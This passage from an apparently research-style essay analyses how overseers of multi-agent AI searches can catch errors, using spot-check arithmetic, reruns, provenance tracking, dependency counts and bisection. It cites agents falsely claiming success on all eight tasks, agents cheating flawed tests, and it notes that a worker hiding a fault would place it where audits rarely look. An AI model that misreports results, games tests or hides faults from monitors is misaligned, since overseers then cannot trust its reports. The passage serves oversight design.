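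### The arithmetic of spot checks

Suppose an overseer checks a random 5% of entries and recognises every bad entry it checks. If 20 workers each make a separate mistake, the overseer catches at least one with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If instead the workers make no mistakes of their own but all build on one bad early entry, only that entry contains the fault. The probability of catching it is then 5%, whether 20 or 200 workers build on it.

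In both cases the overseer finds 5% of the bad entries on average, but one audit will probably catch at least one of 20 separate mistakes and will usually miss a single early one. An overseer who draws a new random 5% each time needs 14 audits for a better than even chance of finding the early mistake, and workers keep building on it in the meantime.

An overseer is more likely to discover a bad entry if later entries show traces of the fault. If checking an entry that builds on the bad one has a 10% chance of exposing it, the probability of discovery rises to 14% with 20 such entries and to 65% with 200. An overseer is therefore much more likely to find an early error by asking where each claim came from than by checking only whether the worker used it correctly.

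### Rerun, trace, and check what others build on

An overseer doesn't need to sample steps when each one comes with a formal proof, as in SAT solving, because a program can check all the proofs. In other searches, the overseer needs a way to choose which steps to check.

An organiser can require somebody to rerun a result before anyone adopts it. Reruns add little work if adoption is rare. For example, they add 5% if each takes as long as the original attempt and workers adopt one result in 20. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes a test in which an agent claimed success on all eight of its tasks without a single verified result. The gap between claimed and verified success closed only when the software enforced verification. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) describes a team of agents that reanalyses published studies and can't start until one of them has reproduced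 the original result. This example shows that the rule is workable, but not how many errors it prevents.

Reruns catch invented and lucky results, but not cheating if the second run uses the same flawed test. Vaid therefore recommends labelling code as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests. Reruns also miss false dead ends, as do the repeat runs in AutoScientists. Rerunning the other 19 attempts too would double the number of runs in the search.

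Another safeguard is to record which earlier entries each result builds on. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a store that does this. When a check exposes a bad entry, the organiser can find and reopen everything that depends on it. The links are also meant to stop copies from counting as independent support, and Li and colleagues tested this under ideal conditions. They gave the software perfect knowledge of which sources had copied which, and had it admit only claims with two independent sources. It rejected every copied claim, even when the copy used different words. But knowing where claims came from didn't help it separate true ones from false ones. It admitted 95% of false claims that had a second, independent source, and 90% of true ones.

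The links will also be incomplete. The agents running on a Qwen model never declared that they had built on a shared claim. Software can log which entries a worker opened but not which ones it relied on. Even with working links to every source, Nakayashiki's agents usually didn't follow the one that mattered.

It may therefore be better to decide for the workers which entries to check. When Nakayashiki redirected one of the two checks to the outdated warning, the number of decisions that followed the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. An overseer wouldn't know which note was outdated, as Nakayashiki did. But in a later experiment, telling agents to prefer checking notes that ruled out an option they were considering worked about as well. That instruction suited the experiment, because the outdated note ruled out the most tempting option.

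An overseer can also count how many entries build directly on each one. Suppose a search has 1,000 entries, and each after the first builds on one earlier entry. That makes 999 links, so at most 49 entries can have 20 or more others built directly on them. With 50 checks, the same 5% as before, the overseer could check every entry as soon as it reached 20. The overseer would then be certain to check a bad early entry that 200 workers use directly, and at most 20 entries would have built directly on it by then.

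The count is useless in a relay, because every entry has exactly one direct successor, and counting indirect successors would flag almost all of them. But if a verifier can test the state at any point, and an error persists once it has entered, the overseer can test the middle of the chain, then the middle of whichever half contains the first error, and keep halving. This finds the first bad entry among 1,000 in about ten tests.

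None of these experiments chose what to check by counting dependent entries, and none tested the three replies together in a search by short-lived workers. The counting rule would also leave rarely used entries unchecked, and a worker with something to hide would put it there, so an overseer should also check some entries at random.
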